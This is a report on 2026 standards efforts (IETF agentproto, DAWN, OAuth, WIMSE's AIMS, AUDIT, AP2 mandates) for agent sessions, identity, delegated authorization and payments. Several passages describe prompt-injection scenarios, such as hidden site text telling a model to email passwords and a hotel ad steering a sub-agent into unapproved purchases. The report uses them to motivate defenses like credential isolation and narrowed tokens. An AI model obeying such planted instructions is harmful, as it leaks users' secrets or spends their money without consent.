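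The organizers drafted a charter with three documents: an overview, a protocol for long-lived sessions between agents or between agents and tools, and a protocol for agents to carry out tasks together. Raggett summarized the charter on a W3C mailing list in January and wrote that the group expected to use A2A as the baseline for the third document.

By the Shenzhen meeting in March 2026, there were enough competing efforts to justify a session comparing them. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) describes this BoF, held on March 18, as a session to summarize work at the IETF, the W3C, the Linux Foundation and the mobile standards body 3GPP, and to identify what the IETF could pursue. It was not intended to form a group. Jennings (2026), in *AI Protocols*, presented the Montreal organizers' plan there. Two of the plan's four topics concern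 permissions: keeping a human in the loop, and access tokens with tight limits.

The next day, about 40 people in person and 60 online attended a side meeting on agent security. According to the *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*, the talks covered gaps in current standards and how agents from different organizations should authenticate and authorize each other.

The plan had changed again by June, when Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Communication Protocols*, requested a session in Vienna that could lead to a working group. The request proposed only one entirely new protocol, for agent sessions. It also proposed a framework document explaining how to combine existing IETF protocols for agents. The framework would cover access tokens tied to specific operations, but Krishnan expected the groups that owned the existing protocols to write any extensions, so the hardest work on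 permissions would happen in those groups.

### Vienna: what the proponents wanted

The two-hour agentproto session took place on July 23. Of its nine proponents, three worked for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Alibaba, Nokia and China Mobile. Rosenberg, the ninth, listed a personal address. The two Cisco affiliations come from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that co-chair Orie Steele compiled with the AI agent Claude Code from the note-takers' records, the chat log and the slides. The draft describes its names and affiliations as provisional.

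In the presenters' example, a user booking a business trip through an agent tells it partway through to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The agent may already have passed the hotel booking to another agent, which has contacted the hotel. The cancellation has to reach every program working on the hotel without affecting the flight. The presenters argued that HTTP does not address this because it treats each request separately, and that newer protocols for live media have no features for agents.

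A proposed session layer would sit below MCP and A2A and above the protocols that move data across the network. It would let voice, text and large files share one conversation, and let agents pause and resume tasks or recover from a lost connection.

At the end, the chairs took eight shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
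| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The fourth and sixth results look contradictory, since the scope was part of the charter. Most people probably wanted a group and expected to fix its charter later. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned against confusing "correct" with "complete". A "no" on scope could therefore mean that the scope was wrong or only that it was unfinished.

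The last result should worry the proponents more, because a protocol has no effect until someone implements it. The chairs added this question during the session, and only 110 people answered, compared with 194 for the question before it. Of the 110, 42 said they would implement the resulting protocol and 28 said they would not. These figures are a poor forecast of implementation, though, because many people at IETF meetings don't build agent software, and with the scope unsettled, nobody knew exactly what they would be implementing.

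### The objections to scope

Some participants doubted that the problem was specific to agents or that a new protocol should solve it. George Fletcher thought the problem sounded like joining several kinds of connection into one, which other software might also want. Richard Barnes noted that core protocols such as DNS and HTTP have no way to pause and resume, and suggested leaving this to applications. Mark Nottingham asked why building it into the protocol was better than letting the programs at each end manage it. Lionel Morand of Huawei conceded the problem was not necessarily specific to AI, but argued that agents offered concrete cases to start with.

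Others accepted the problem but would have described it differently. Ted Hardie, a former chair of the Internet Architecture Board, suggested focusing on "context", the information about a task that has to move with it between companies or devices. Rosenberg found this helpful. Brian Trammell warned that the term would confuse AI researchers and asked for the smallest set of functions that would make the new part work.

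People also disagreed about the framework. Hardie wanted to write it first, and Rosenberg thought it would help explain how the layers fit together. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping it, Arnaud Taddei opposed it, and Trammell would have used it only as a reference for terms. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that he said arguably nobody ever deployed.

Farrell also objected that the authorization information agents would pass around is very complicated, and that there was no proof of concept showing how to handle it safely. He would have waited for others to build one and then decided which gaps the IETF should fill. That seems reasonable for permissions, because a mistake in a shared protocol could expose every service that uses it.

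Suresh Krishnan of Cisco said the proponents expected OAuth to cover what an agent may do. But a session protocol can't avoid permissions altogether. Pamela Dingle pointed out that a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available. If the traveler cancels her trip, for example, something has to tell the travel company's agent to stop searching. Naveed Ihsanullah asked whether anyone would keep a lasting record of who owned an agent, since sessions end and credentials expire.

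Dick Hardt thought "session" might be too narrow because it implies only two parties. His AAuth protocol has "missions", which provide context for all the interactions that serve one goal. Hardie replied that a token linking a request to a mission is different from one that authorizes an action, and that designers should keep them separate. For instance, the airline might learn that a request belongs to the traveler's Lisbon trip without learning that her limit is $600.

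### Why would MCP and A2A developers rebuild?

Santosh Pallagatti observed that MCP and A2A already handle sessions and context at scale, and asked why their developers would move to a new IETF layer. This was harder to answer because, as Maxwell Gerber noted in the chat, the next version of MCP was about to remove sessions. Rosenberg argued that MCP's difficulty with sessions showed the need for a better design that kept sessions and still let operators spread the work over many machines. But the difficulty may equally show that most MCP servers don't need sessions, since developers had asked for their removal.

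Parisa Foroughi said A2A already has an identifier that agents share when they work toward the same objective. Trammell suggested the IETF could define what such an identifier means and let A2A adopt the definition. Developers would be much more likely to accept this than a new layer under everything they have built. Dan Druta asked for wording in the charter to calm fears of "rip-and-replace".

The case for a new layer is stronger for agents that handle live audio and video. A user who interrupts a spoken answer expects the agent to stop at once, even if it is also sending a large file. The presenters said WebSocket, the usual way to keep a web connection open, cannot give one stream priority or close only part of a conversation. Taddei wanted the group's work to center on this.

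Even a good design would need agreement from people outside the IETF. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has its own transport working group for session mechanics, and the IETF chairs said at the meeting that they could coordinate with such projects but not direct them. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that "David (from MCP)", presumably lead maintainer David Soria Parra, had proposed a change to the charter. The proposal suggests a willingness to cooperate but does not commit MCP to using the result.

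### No charter from a show of hands

Participants had no power to charter a working group, although Hayes reported on the news site Forkast that they had "voted 154-51 to charter the agentproto working group". The chairs still had to confirm the results on a mailing list and reopen the discussion of scope, and the IESG would then have to approve a charter.

The datatracker, the IETF's public database of groups and documents, listed *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* as a BoF with no charter in early July. On July 28, five days after the session, it listed twelve related drafts, all written by individuals and none adopted by a group. Two later IETF documents mention agentproto, one as a group to coordinate with and the other as related work. They show that the effort was still active in the autumn, but not whether it had a charter, so its formal status in December is unclear.

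### DAWN gets a charter, DMSC was not seeking one

DAWN, a proposal on how software finds agents, had its own session in Vienna on July 21. The speakers included Arashmid Akhavain of Huawei and Kehan Yao of China Mobile, both also proponents of agentproto. The proposal then moved through the usual stages. The IESG put a draft charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), out for comment until August 31 and had approved a revised version by October 22. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, mistook the lack of an immediate charter for a refusal.

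Under the approved IETF charter, the group will specify how a client learns an agent's address, type, services and communication protocol. The charter covers three settings: a local network such as a shop's, a single organization, and parties on the public internet that already trust each other. The traveler's agent might use the resulting protocol to find the booking agent of an airline where she is a customer, but not to search the whole internet for cheap airlines, because the charter excludes that kind of indexing. A2A's agent cards already provide similar information, but only for agents that use A2A.

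DAWN's charter also excludes managing agents' identities and deciding which agents to trust, so the airline would have to handle both by other means. Under the timetable in the August draft, the protocol would go to the IESG in December 2027, more than two years after the Montreal side meeting.

Dynamic multi-agent secured collaboration (DMSC) also had a session in Vienna. The agentproto chairs' slides list it as a BoF that would not form a working group. Supporters could use the session to refine the problem, but they would need to take further steps before the IETF could charter one.

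### Permissions go to OAuth and WIMSE

The IETF's most direct commitment on permissions is in the OAuth group's new charter, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), which the IESG approved after taking comments until May 31. The charter now includes an item on "Complex Delegation", which covers agents working on behalf of users, including agents that, like the traveler's, act across several organizations.

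The charter allows "new mechanisms or/and extensions", so the group can decide later whether to extend OAuth gradually or write something separate, such as a replacement like Hardt's AAuth.

The charter sets no date for the agent work. Its target for sending OAuth 2.1 to the IESG is December 2026, twenty-one months after MCP first based its authorization rules on the unfinished draft. The other December target is Transaction Tokens, which carry a user's identity and the context of a request through a chain of services inside one organization.

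WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) works on identity for software that runs across several systems. By September 9, it had adopted the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). Aaron Parecki, who had helped shape MCP's login rules, was one of the draft's six authors. The draft introduces AIMS, the Agent Identity Management System, and explains how to apply existing standards to agents instead of defining a new protocol.

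IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from inside the project, describes the authors' frustration with proposals that kept reinventing token formats and other basic parts. It calls the problem "an assembly gap" rather than "a standards gap." That reasoning probably made adoption easier, because the group did not have to choose between rival protocols. Adoption makes the group responsible for the text but does not mean that its members agree with all of it.

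### San Francisco: tracing who authorized what

If the traveler's agent buys a $700 ticket, her app has the $600 instruction, the airline has the purchase, and the card issuer and the travel company's agent may have other records that help explain what happened. AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) is meant to let these parties connect their records. Kühlewind (2026) proposed it in May with Henk Birkholz and Pamela Dingle. Kühlewind works for Ericsson and Dingle for Microsoft.

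Kühlewind and Birkholz sent the OAuth list a charter proposing four deliverables: an architecture, a common format for audit records, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment. The records would show which user, agent and service took part, who passed authority to whom, and how permissions changed. The group would not decide what companies must record or how long they must keep it. An audit trail would not have stopped the purchase, though it might help settle who should pay for it.

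On July 6 the IESG declined Kühlewind's request for a Vienna session, according to the request's datatracker history. AUDIT came back at the San Francisco meeting of November 14 to 20. The IETF agenda allowed 90 minutes, with talks on use by individuals, the management of cloud services, and audio and text conversations. Half an hour went to open discussion of the scope and charter, and ten minutes to formal questions for attendees. It is not clear how they answered, but even a strong yes would only have started the charter process. DAWN took about three months to go from its BoF to an approved charter, and at that pace AUDIT would get one in February 2027.

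Audit records would reveal a good deal about users. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after the San Francisco meeting, Flanagan (2026) contrasts a record of someone visiting airline websites with a record of what that person told an agent. The instructions might mention a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the person's employer doesn't know about. Flanagan worries that services could use shared identifiers to piece such details together. The AUDIT proposal included "privacy-aware" deployment advice, but the conflict between auditing and privacy is hard to remove, because a record that explains why an agent acted has to include some of what the user wanted.

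Flanagan also describes a joint session of OAuth and WIMSE about client identifiers, which don't always distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. This becomes a practical problem when an agent starts a sub-agent. Flanagan adds that a service may not need the customer's name to check that the agent has authority to act.

### The W3C's agent groups

The W3C, which develops standards for the web, has mostly left agents to its community groups. Anyone can join these groups, but their reports are not W3C standards. The AI Agent Protocol Community Group was quiet for much of 2026, but traffic on its mailing list rose from 11 messages in September to 132 in October, according to the W3C's mail archives. Another group, on semantic communication between agents, was still revising its charter in December 2025 (陳, 2025). On April 7, 2026, the W3C's credentials group heard a proposal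 to add identity and delegation to MCP and banned bots from its own mailing list, according to the meeting's minutes. In October, Flanagan (2026) found in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that the two organizations duplicate each other's work less directly than readers might expect.

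## What the IETF drafts would require of an agent

AIMS, the agent identity model that WIMSE has adopted, would give every agent its own identity, short-lived credentials, and tokens that identify to each service the agent and whoever it is acting for. It does not specify how much an agent may spend or when it must ask first. Several individual drafts propose ways to pass such limits from the user to the services that have to enforce them, but none had official standing when it appeared.

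### AIMS, layer by layer

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that does a job. Their agent alternates between calling a language model and calling outside tools until the model or the program's own logic ends the task. Companies already have ways to identify programs that call each other, so their draft reuses those and adds OAuth for authority granted by a user.

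The model has six layers, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. Identifier. Every agent MUST have exactly one, written like a web address and unique within the organization or platform that issues it. SPIFFE identifiers, already common in cloud systems, qualify.
2. Credentials. The agent MUST hold a credential that ties its identifier to a cryptographic key and has an expiry time. The credential SHOULD be short-lived.
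3. Provisioning. Before issuing or renewing a credential, a service checks evidence about the agent's software and the machine it runs on. Each deployer decides how much evidence is enough.
4. Authentication. The agent uses its key to prove its identity to the model, the tools and other agents.
5. Authorization. OAuth servers issue tokens for what the agent may do.
6. Monitoring. The deployer MUST keep records that allow someone to reconstruct what the agent did, and services can cut an agent's access when they receive a warning.

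Policy, the rules for all of this, applies to every layer, and so does compliance, the check that the system follows them.

The second layer would rule out shared API keys, which Otsuka and colleagues found many organizations give their agents. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern because they carry no identity, last too long and work for anyone who copies them.

Authentication is harder when requests pass through intermediaries, as they often do. If a proxy in front of the airline's server ends a mutual TLS connection and starts another, the server no longer sees the agent's certificate. The agent can instead sign each message, so that its proof of identity still reaches the server. But an attacker could capture a signed message and send it again, so the airline has to check who the message was for, when it expires and whether it has arrived before.

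These details may change because they come from the July 2026 text by Kasselman and colleagues, which WIMSE has since replaced with its own version. The July text was meant to become an informational document, and its MUSTs would bind only people who claimed to follow it.

The argument that the necessary standards mostly exist is a little generous. IDPro's account lists WIMSE and transaction tokens among technology "deployed at planet scale". That is true of OAuth 2.0, but WIMSE's credential formats and transaction tokens were still Internet-Drafts in July. Nine other specifications among the draft's normative references, the documents a developer needs to follow it, were also Internet-Drafts. The minutes of WIMSE's June meeting (IETF, 2026) describe the authorization layer as a "Maze of OAuth specs", some of them not yet standards.

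### Keeping credentials away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues allow no exceptions to the rule that the language model MUST NOT have access to the agent's credentials or to any others that its tools and services need. When the traveler's model outputs a request to search for Friday flights, the program around it attaches the token and sends the request. The program then passes the fares, but not the token, back to the model.

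Keeping credentials away from the model limits the harm from prompt injection. If a travel site contains hidden text telling the model to email its passwords to a stranger, a model that has never seen the passwords can't send them. In a message to the WIMSE list about the draft, one participant argued that designers should treat the part of an agent that faces the model as untrusted and should not let it hold or use credentials directly.

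This prevents theft of the token but not its misuse. The hidden text could instead cause the model to request a $3,000 ticket, and the surrounding program would attach a valid token to the request. Blocking that purchase requires another safeguard, such as a limit in the token or a person who refuses to approve it.

The rule is hard to follow with coding agents, because a model that can run commands on a laptop can often read the settings files where developers leave their keys. The developer has to move the keys somewhere the model's commands can't reach. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) goes further than AIMS and would keep the underlying OAuth tokens from the agent itself, so that a break-in at the agent would expose less.

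### The tokens for one trip

In AIMS, the traveler's request is a mission, a task usually given in ordinary language. The agent is supposed to work out which permissions it needs before asking for any, but Kasselman and colleagues leave the translation from task to permissions out of scope. Someone else has to turn "a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under $600" into requests that the calendar company and the airline understand.

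For the calendar, the agent uses the ordinary OAuth exchange, except that it proves its identity with its short-lived credential instead of a stored secret. The resulting token identifies both the traveler and the agent, and the calendar server MUST take both into account. This is clearly better than an agent that logs in with her password, because the calendar company can tell her actions from the agent's.

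Some of the agent's work doesn't involve the traveler's account. If its operator subscribes to a fare database, for example, the agent can use the client credentials grant to get a token for the database on its own behalf. That token doesn't identify the traveler or give access to anything of hers.

A transaction token protects the purchase once it reaches the airline, which may have separate internal programs for seats, prices and payment. If those programs pass the agent's access token to each other, an attacker who finds it in a log could use it to buy a different ticket. The airline can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token that covers only this purchase and records the $580 price. The transaction token becomes invalid if anyone changes the price, and it doesn't work as an access token.

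| Credential | What it would contain on this trip | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Access token for the traveler | Traveler, agent, calendar service, `calendar.read`, expiry time | The calendar server |
| Access token for the agent itself | Agent, fare database, permission to search | The fare database |
| Transaction token | Traveler, this purchase, $580, a transaction number | The airline's internal programs |
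| Cross-company grant | Traveler's identity, addressed to the airline's authorization server | That server, which exchanges it for an access token |

None of these has to contain the $600 limit. If someone tricked the agent into ordering a $3,000 seat, the transaction token would record $3,000.

### Crossing from one company to another

The airline's authorization server has never interacted with the calendar company's. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agent first exchange its existing token for a signed grant addressed to the airline's authorization server. The agent then presents the grant to that server, which checks the signature and issues its own token.

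The airline has to trust whoever signed the grant. This is realistic inside a business, because an employer's login provider can vouch for employees at every service the employer buys. A variant called the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is designed to spare those employees a new login at each service. The OAuth group was still revising it in May 2026, according to its list of drafts, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*. A consumer has no employer to vouch for her at an airline, so she will probably have to sign in there too.

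Reece (2026), in *Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, says the problem is growing because agents increasingly call tools and agents run by other organizations. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) offers a partial solution for companies that host many agents. Carleton, the Anthropic engineer who sponsored MCP's rule on issuer names, proposes that the hosting platform give each agent a permanent identifier and sign its grants with an issuer specific to the customer. The airline would decide once whether to trust that issuer and could then recognize all the customer's agents. This would be easy for large platforms, but a traveler running an agent on her own computer would still need someone the airline trusts.

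### When a click counts as approval

If the agent shows the traveler the $580 flight in its own chat window and she clicks "yes", Kasselman and colleagues do not accept her click as authorization. The agent MUST NOT rely solely on a confirmation in its own interface, and the approval has to be tied to a grant from the authorization server.

One way to do this is CIBA, an OpenID protocol in which the authorization server contacts the user separately, for instance through a notification on her phone. The airline then learns of her approval from its own server and doesn't have to trust the agent's report of it. MCP has no equivalent, because the user's answer to an MCP server's question comes back through the client.

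The authorization server decides whether an action needs approval, and the draft sets no threshold. If approval is needed, the server SHOULD either refuse the request or ask the user. The traveler might want to be asked before every purchase, while the airline might prefer to ask only about expensive ones, since each question could lose the sale. According to the draft, CIBA fits badly when confirmation becomes necessary halfway through a task, because only the client can start the process.

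### What a sub-agent's token should contain

OAuth already has a way to issue a new token when the traveler's agent hands the fare search to the travel company's agent. Under RFC 8693, Token Exchange, a program presents an existing token and receives another for a different purpose. The new token can name the program now acting in a field called `act`, with earlier programs nested inside it.

RFC 8693 doesn't require the second token to carry less authority than the first. A comment on the OAuth list, *IETF CRE12 COMMENT*, points out that a sub-agent could request every scope the user originally granted. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the earlier names in the chain are only informational, and that the standard doesn't explain how to check the path from one exchange to the next.

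*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes rules that would fix this for tokens issued by one authorization server. In the flight example, the two agents' tokens would differ as follows.

| Part of the token | Traveler's agent | Travel company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Person it acts for (`sub`) | The traveler | The traveler |
| Agent she approved (`client_id`) | Her own agent | Her own agent |
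| Program acting now (`act`) | Not needed | The travel company's agent |
| Permitted actions | Search and book | Search only |
| Price ceiling | $600 per booking | Not needed |
| Key required to use it | Her agent's | The travel company's agent's |
| Further delegation | One level | None |

Without narrowing, the travel company's agent could also book tickets. If it then read a hidden instruction in a hotel advertisement, it might buy a ticket the traveler had never seen, and the airline would have no reason to refuse. The airline's records could also be wrong, because a system that reads only `client_id` would attribute the purchase to the traveler's own agent. McGuinness therefore requires services that log or authorize callers to read the `act` field.

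In this scheme the authorization server checks each handover. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would instead let an agent sign a narrower token for the next agent without contacting the server, and the airline would check the whole series of signatures. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) would likewise let any service confirm offline that no step has increased the authority passed on, whether in scope, amount or time.

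*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the authorization server involved but improves the record of what it did. The `act` field lists who acted but not the limits on each of them, and the delegating agent never signs it. Under the draft, each handover produces a structured record that includes those limits and the delegating agent's signature. After a dispute, the airline could see that the travel company's agent took part and that it was only supposed to search.

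### Missions: approving a task

McGuinness's larger aim is to let a person approve a task once and have every later token depend on that approval. The process has five steps:

1. The agent sends the authorization server a description of the task, the services involved and an end date. It sends this directly and not through the browser, where other software could alter it.
2. The server works out specific permissions, such as searching for fares and booking one for up to $600.
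3. The traveler reviews those permissions and approves them. The server stores the task and the permissions with a hash of each, a fingerprint that reveals any later change.
4. Each token the agent gets for the task carries some or all of the permissions, along with the mission's identifier.
5. When the traveler cancels the mission or it expires, the server stops issuing and renewing tokens for it.

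In the draft's example, an agent reconciles a company's invoices and may post adjustments under $500. The token gives that limit as an amount and a currency, so the accounting system can enforce it. The traveler's $600 has so far lacked such a field. A service that supports missions MUST refuse a request if it can't enforce a limit in the token. An older service that reads only scopes would ignore the limit, so McGuinness requires deployers to send requests for that service through a system that can check it.

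The basic design doesn't track total spending, so an agent with a ceiling of $600 per booking could buy two tickets at $580 each. McGuinness leaves budgets to an experimental companion draft, and the payment networks are doing their own work on signed spending mandates.

The conversion from words to permissions is uncertain too. Two authorization servers may derive different permissions from the same request, and McGuinness thinks each server is entitled to do so. The results are more predictable when the agent proposes exact permissions and the server only narrows them. If the server uses a model to generate permissions from free text, the same request may produce different permissions on different days. The traveler approves the resulting permissions, which protects her provided she reads them.

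McGuinness also separates a task's identity from the authority to act on it, much as Hardie recommended in Vienna. A service enforces the detailed permissions and can use the mission identifier for its records. But all the services receive the same identifier, so they could combine their information about the traveler's trip. McGuinness chose this design to help auditors and leaves a more private version for later.

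Dick Hardt's AAuth has its own version, set out in the exploratory draft *AAuth-Mission* (April 2026). It borrows from a military doctrine in which a commander gives subordinates an objective and lets them choose how to reach it. McGuinness builds on OAuth, which the calendar company and the airline already run, whereas they would have to adopt another protocol to use Hardt's version.

### Alibaba's combined framework

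*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would replace most scopes with small programs written in Rego, a language for access rules. Its example rule lets an agent add items to a shopping cart if the amount is $50 or less. The traveler's rule could allow a booking only if the destination is Lisbon, the date is Friday and the fare is under $600. The airline would check each request against the rule, so a limit could depend on circumstances that no list of scopes could cover.

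The framework has five other parts: a cryptographic identity for the agent, proof of the user's identity across companies, a consent step, signed evidence of that consent, and a record of delegation. The evidence includes the text shown to the user and how and when she confirmed it. If she later disputes a charge, the airline can show what she agreed to. Both the delegating agent and the authorization server sign each delegation, so neither can invent one alone.

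Liu and colleagues also want refusals to explain what the agent is missing. Normally an agent that lacks permission learns little except that the request failed. Under their framework, the airline would list the missing permissions and any conditions, and say whether the user must consent. The agent could then prepare a proper request even at an airline its developer had never heard of. Because these replies would also reveal some of the airline's rules to a hostile agent, Liu and colleagues advise keeping them brief.

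The airline has to run a policy engine and accept rules that an agent may have written, which could contain code meant to overload the engine or send data elsewhere. The draft recommends size limits and a restricted set of functions. It also warns that a token holding the rule, the evidence and the delegation record may be too large for an ordinary web request. Using references to documents stored elsewhere would shrink the token but require more lookups.

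Companies can adopt the framework in stages, starting with identities that agents issue to themselves and tokens installed in advance. That makes it easier to try, but these first-stage credentials look much like the static keys AIMS discourages. The full process, with consent at the time of the request, is for sensitive operations and access across companies. Parecki co-wrote both drafts, and the Alibaba framework can use WIMSE identities, so a company could combine parts of the two.

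### Huawei's limit for a group of agents

Sub-agents with narrow tokens may still be able to do too much together. Suppose the traveler's agent asks three sub-agents to find and book the best flight, and each has permission to make one booking. Each token stays within the original permission, but the traveler could end up with three tickets.

*OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an optional group token. A leading agent asks the authorization server for one token that covers the whole group and a narrower one for each member. No member may have a permission the group lacks, and the members' numerical limits must not add up to more than the group's. If the group may book once, only one of the three sub-agents can receive that permission. The server rejects any request that breaks either rule.

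The leading agent can ask the server to revoke a member's token as soon as that member's part of the job ends. This also limits the damage from a break-in, because a sub-agent that collected health data in the morning needn't still have access in the afternoon. However, the leading agent chooses the sub-agents and requests their permissions. If an attacker controls it, the group limit still holds, but the limits on individual members are much less useful.

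Song and colleagues also want to reduce traffic. In their basic scheme, the leading agent gets tokens for all its helpers at once, so the authorization server doesn't have to deal with each helper separately.

### One consent for a whole workflow

Another proposal from Huawei reduces how often a person has to answer permission requests. If an agent requests each scope only when a tool refuses access, the traveler might see four screens, one each for reading her calendar, searching fares, booking the flight and adding the calendar entry.

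*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) would have each tool list its required scopes in its public description. The agent plans the workflow, collects the scopes from all the tools and groups them by authorization server. It removes duplicates and any scope that a broader one already includes, then asks for permission once per server. The traveler would see two screens, one from the calendar company and one from the airline, and the agent would be less likely to buy the ticket and then get stuck because it couldn't write to her calendar.

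The reduction in approval requests depends on a reliable plan. If the agent finds a cheaper airline halfway through, it needs another approval, which Jia and Peng require agents to be able to handle. Their method also works against the gradual permission requests that MCP introduced in November 2025, because an agent that asks fewer times has more access from the start.

Jia and Peng acknowledge two risks. The agent may keep permissions from steps it has finished, so it SHOULD exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke what remains at the end. A user who sees a long list of permissions may also approve it without understanding it. They suggest grouping the list by step and perhaps requiring a separate confirmation for risky permissions, though these confirmations would bring back some of the questions they set out to remove.

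The proposals differ most in what they show the person and whether a service would ever receive the $600 limit.

| Proposal | What the traveler approves | What happens to the $600 limit |
|---|---|---|
| McGuinness's mission | A task and its permissions | The token carries it as a ceiling on each booking |
| Alibaba's framework | An operation, with a rule behind it | The airline checks it as a condition in the rule |
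| Huawei's group tokens | Authority that the group will share | A quota could cover it, if the airline defines one |
| Huawei's single consent | All the scopes needed from one server | The agent keeps it |

Some of these drafts could work together. An agent could collect its permissions in advance, as Jia and Peng suggest, and present them as one mission. The traveler would still need a screen she could understand, and none of the drafts reports a test with users.

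### What the drafts leave to deployers

Kasselman and colleagues put the policy out of scope and advise against standardizing it in their framework, because rules depend on local risks, laws and management. A hospital and an online shop shouldn't give agents the same permissions, and a committee of engineers is badly placed to choose for either. They ask only that deployers keep the rules in a form that people can review and that gives consistent results across the system.

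That is sensible, but it means that two agents could both follow AIMS even if one is allowed to spend $600 and the other is allowed to empty a bank account. The deployer also decides how to judge whether the system complies. AIMS is stricter about audit records, which MUST include at least the agent, the person or system it acted for, the action and the decision, and MUST reveal any tampering. An investigator could use them to find out that a bad policy allowed a purchase, but only after the purchase was made.

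McGuinness also acknowledges that checking an action against a mission doesn't show whether the action serves the mission's purpose. An agent with permission to book any Friday flight under $600 could use a valid token to book one within those limits that arrives too late for the traveler's meeting. For actions with serious consequences, McGuinness wants a second layer that evaluates each one as it happens. A separate specification would have to define that layer.

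### Taking authority back along a chain

If the traveler cancels her trip while the travel company's agent is still working, her authorization server can refuse to issue more tokens, but the airline may not know that. In McGuinness's basic design, a token already issued keeps working until it expires. In the draft's example, it expires five minutes after issue, which leaves enough time for the agent to buy a ticket.

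The airline could ask the authorization server about the token at every request. It would then learn of the cancellation almost at once, but each purchase would depend on that server being available. In the drafts that let services check a chain offline, signatures can prove that authority narrowed at each step, but they can't show that the traveler changed her mind a minute ago. Those schemes therefore also need short lifetimes or some way to send out cancellations.

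AIMS points to the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, through which one company can warn others that a session has ended or an account looks suspicious. A service that receives such a warning MUST stop accepting the affected tokens without undue delay. But subscribing is optional, so an airline that hasn't signed up won't receive the warning. The commenter on the OAuth list objected to a 15-minute window for spreading revocations under one such system, because an attacker's program could copy a lot of data in that time. Sweeney proposes that revoking the first grant should also revoke, in real time, every grant that depends on it.

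Revocation is harder when the agents belong to different companies. McGuinness's companion draft covers a single step from one company's authorization server to another's, and leaves longer chains for future work. If the travel company then brings in a hotel's agent, the traveler's server may not have a complete list of the tokens, because it can't see those that another company issues. Revocation also can't undo what the agents have already done, so if the ticket purchase went through before the cancellation arrived, the traveler needs a refund.

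## Payment networks and identity alliances, 2025 to 2026

Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, the traveler's $600 limit becomes part of a signed document that her payment provider must check before releasing any money. Card networks and identity alliances have since begun turning such documents into shared standards, though much of that work was unfinished in late 2026. Unlike the IETF and NIST, card networks set the rules for who pays when a purchase goes wrong.

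### Someone has to take the loss

A disputed card payment involves an agreed amount of money and a routine way to recover it, neither of which exists when an agent leaks a calendar entry. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued her card, the bank can reverse the charge through a chargeback, and the card network's rules determine whether the bank or the merchant bears the loss. US law caps the cardholder's own liability for unauthorized credit card charges at $50, so the bank and the merchant both want evidence of what she authorized.

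Agents make it harder to establish whether a customer authorized a payment. A traveler might give an agent her card to make a purchase, then find a $640 ticket on her statement that she did not authorize. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the parties who might be accountable, including the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment network. Payments are easier to limit than most things agents do, because software can compare an amount with a ceiling much more reliably than it can judge whether an email was appropriate.

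### Mandates and who checks them

A mandate in AP2 is a signed record of what an agent may buy or pay. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet or card network, which holds the user's payment details. If the user is present, she approves one specific purchase. If she will be away, she signs "open" mandates containing conditions, and the agent later signs "closed" ones for the purchase it finds.

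For the flight, the process would run like this:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates from the traveler's request.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows her the terms. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface has the mandates signed. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so another program can't use them.
4. The agent finds a seat, and the airline signs a checkout stating the flight and the price.
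5. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. It sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and releases a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the airline. The airline checks that the order meets the traveler's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token is for this order.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in deterministic code, even if a company uses a language model for the rest of the conversation.

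The traveler's mandates might contain these limits:

| Limit | AP2 field | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ceiling | `payment.amount_range` | At most 60,000 US cents | Credential provider, payment processor |
| Merchant, for the payment | `payment.allowed_payees` | Two named airlines | Credential provider, payment processor |
| Merchant, for the order | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | The same two airlines | The airline |
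| Expiry | `exp` | Thursday at 6 p.m. | Everyone who receives the mandate |
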